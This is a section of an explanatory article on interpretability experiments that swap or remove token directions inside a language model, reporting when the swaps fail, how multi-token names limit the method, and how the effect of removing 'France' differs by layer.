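Anthropic invited several outside researchers to comment on the study. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, find it striking that the swap affects reports and inferences but not routine writing. Dehaene and Naccache, both neuroscientists, compare this to the division between conscious and automatic processing in people. They helped develop the theory of the brain that inspired the study, and their part of the commentary analyses Anthropic's experiments without adding new ones.

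### When the swap fails

Swaps worked much less reliably in a broader test with named subjects. Gurnee and colleagues used prompts such as "the capital of France is" and "most people in France speak", and replaced France with another country in all of them. They did the same with months, animals and number words. The answer that fit the new subject ranked first in 42 of 48 trials with countries, but in only 34 of the other 144 trials, including none of the 48 with number words.

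In a typical failure, the new answer rose in the ranking but the original answer stayed first. Doubling the strength of the swap increased successes from 76 to 101 out of 192, so some failures happened because the swap was too weak. Failures were also more common when the original word's direction was weak before the swap. In those cases the model may have reached the answer in a different way, or represented the same idea in a direction that doesn't match the token.

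The failures with number words suggest that a failed swap doesn't prove the model isn't using a concept. The arithmetic swaps of 21 and 42 worked, so the model can use numbers in this form. But in the same sum, swapping 17 or 4 had almost no effect, even though "seventeen" was readable and the model needed both numbers.

Names with several tokens are a more predictable problem. One question described Tchaikovsky by two of his ballets and asked for his nationality, and the model correctly answered "Russian". The answer stayed the same when the researchers replaced the direction for "tch", the first token of his name, with the direction for "beeth", the first token of Beethoven's. When they used directions for the whole names instead, the answer changed to "German". The model therefore did use its representation of the composer, and the first swap failed because the first-token directions were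 inadequate.

The score that Yang and colleagues used has the same limitation, since it covers only the first token of a name.

Even a single-token word may not name everything its direction represents. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changes the number of legs, but it might also change whatever else the model associates with the two words, which the test doesn't check. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" also doesn't show how those tokens are related. Dehaene and colleagues point out that several of the tokens the lens finds may be facets of a single thing.

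### One word, two uses

Gurnee and colleagues also removed a described entity without replacing it. One of their sentences was "Their trip included croissants, the Louvre, and a climb up the famous iron tower", which implies France. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to name the country in one task and a country the sentence was not describing in another, and kept 63 items on which it did both reliably.

Removing the direction for "France" in later layers, 75 to 92 per cent of the way through the model, made the model less likely to say "France" in response to either question. Removing it in earlier layers, 38 to 54 per cent of the way through, left the model able to name France almost as well as before, but made it wrongly say "France" about five times as often when asked for a different country. Removing another country's direction had a much smaller effect.

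The early "France" evidently helps the model avoid saying the word, although a reader of the top tokens would probably take it as a sign that the model is about to say it. An intervention on one direction can also be incomplete. The model still named the country after the researchers removed "France" from the early layers, so it either had the information in another form or worked it out again later.

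The researchers made the spider swap at every position in the prompt, so its success doesn't show that the model used the vector at the end of "the animal that spins webs". Attention could already have carried the relevant information to later words. Swapping only at that position, one layer at a time, would show whether the answer depends on the same vector that produces the list of top tokens.
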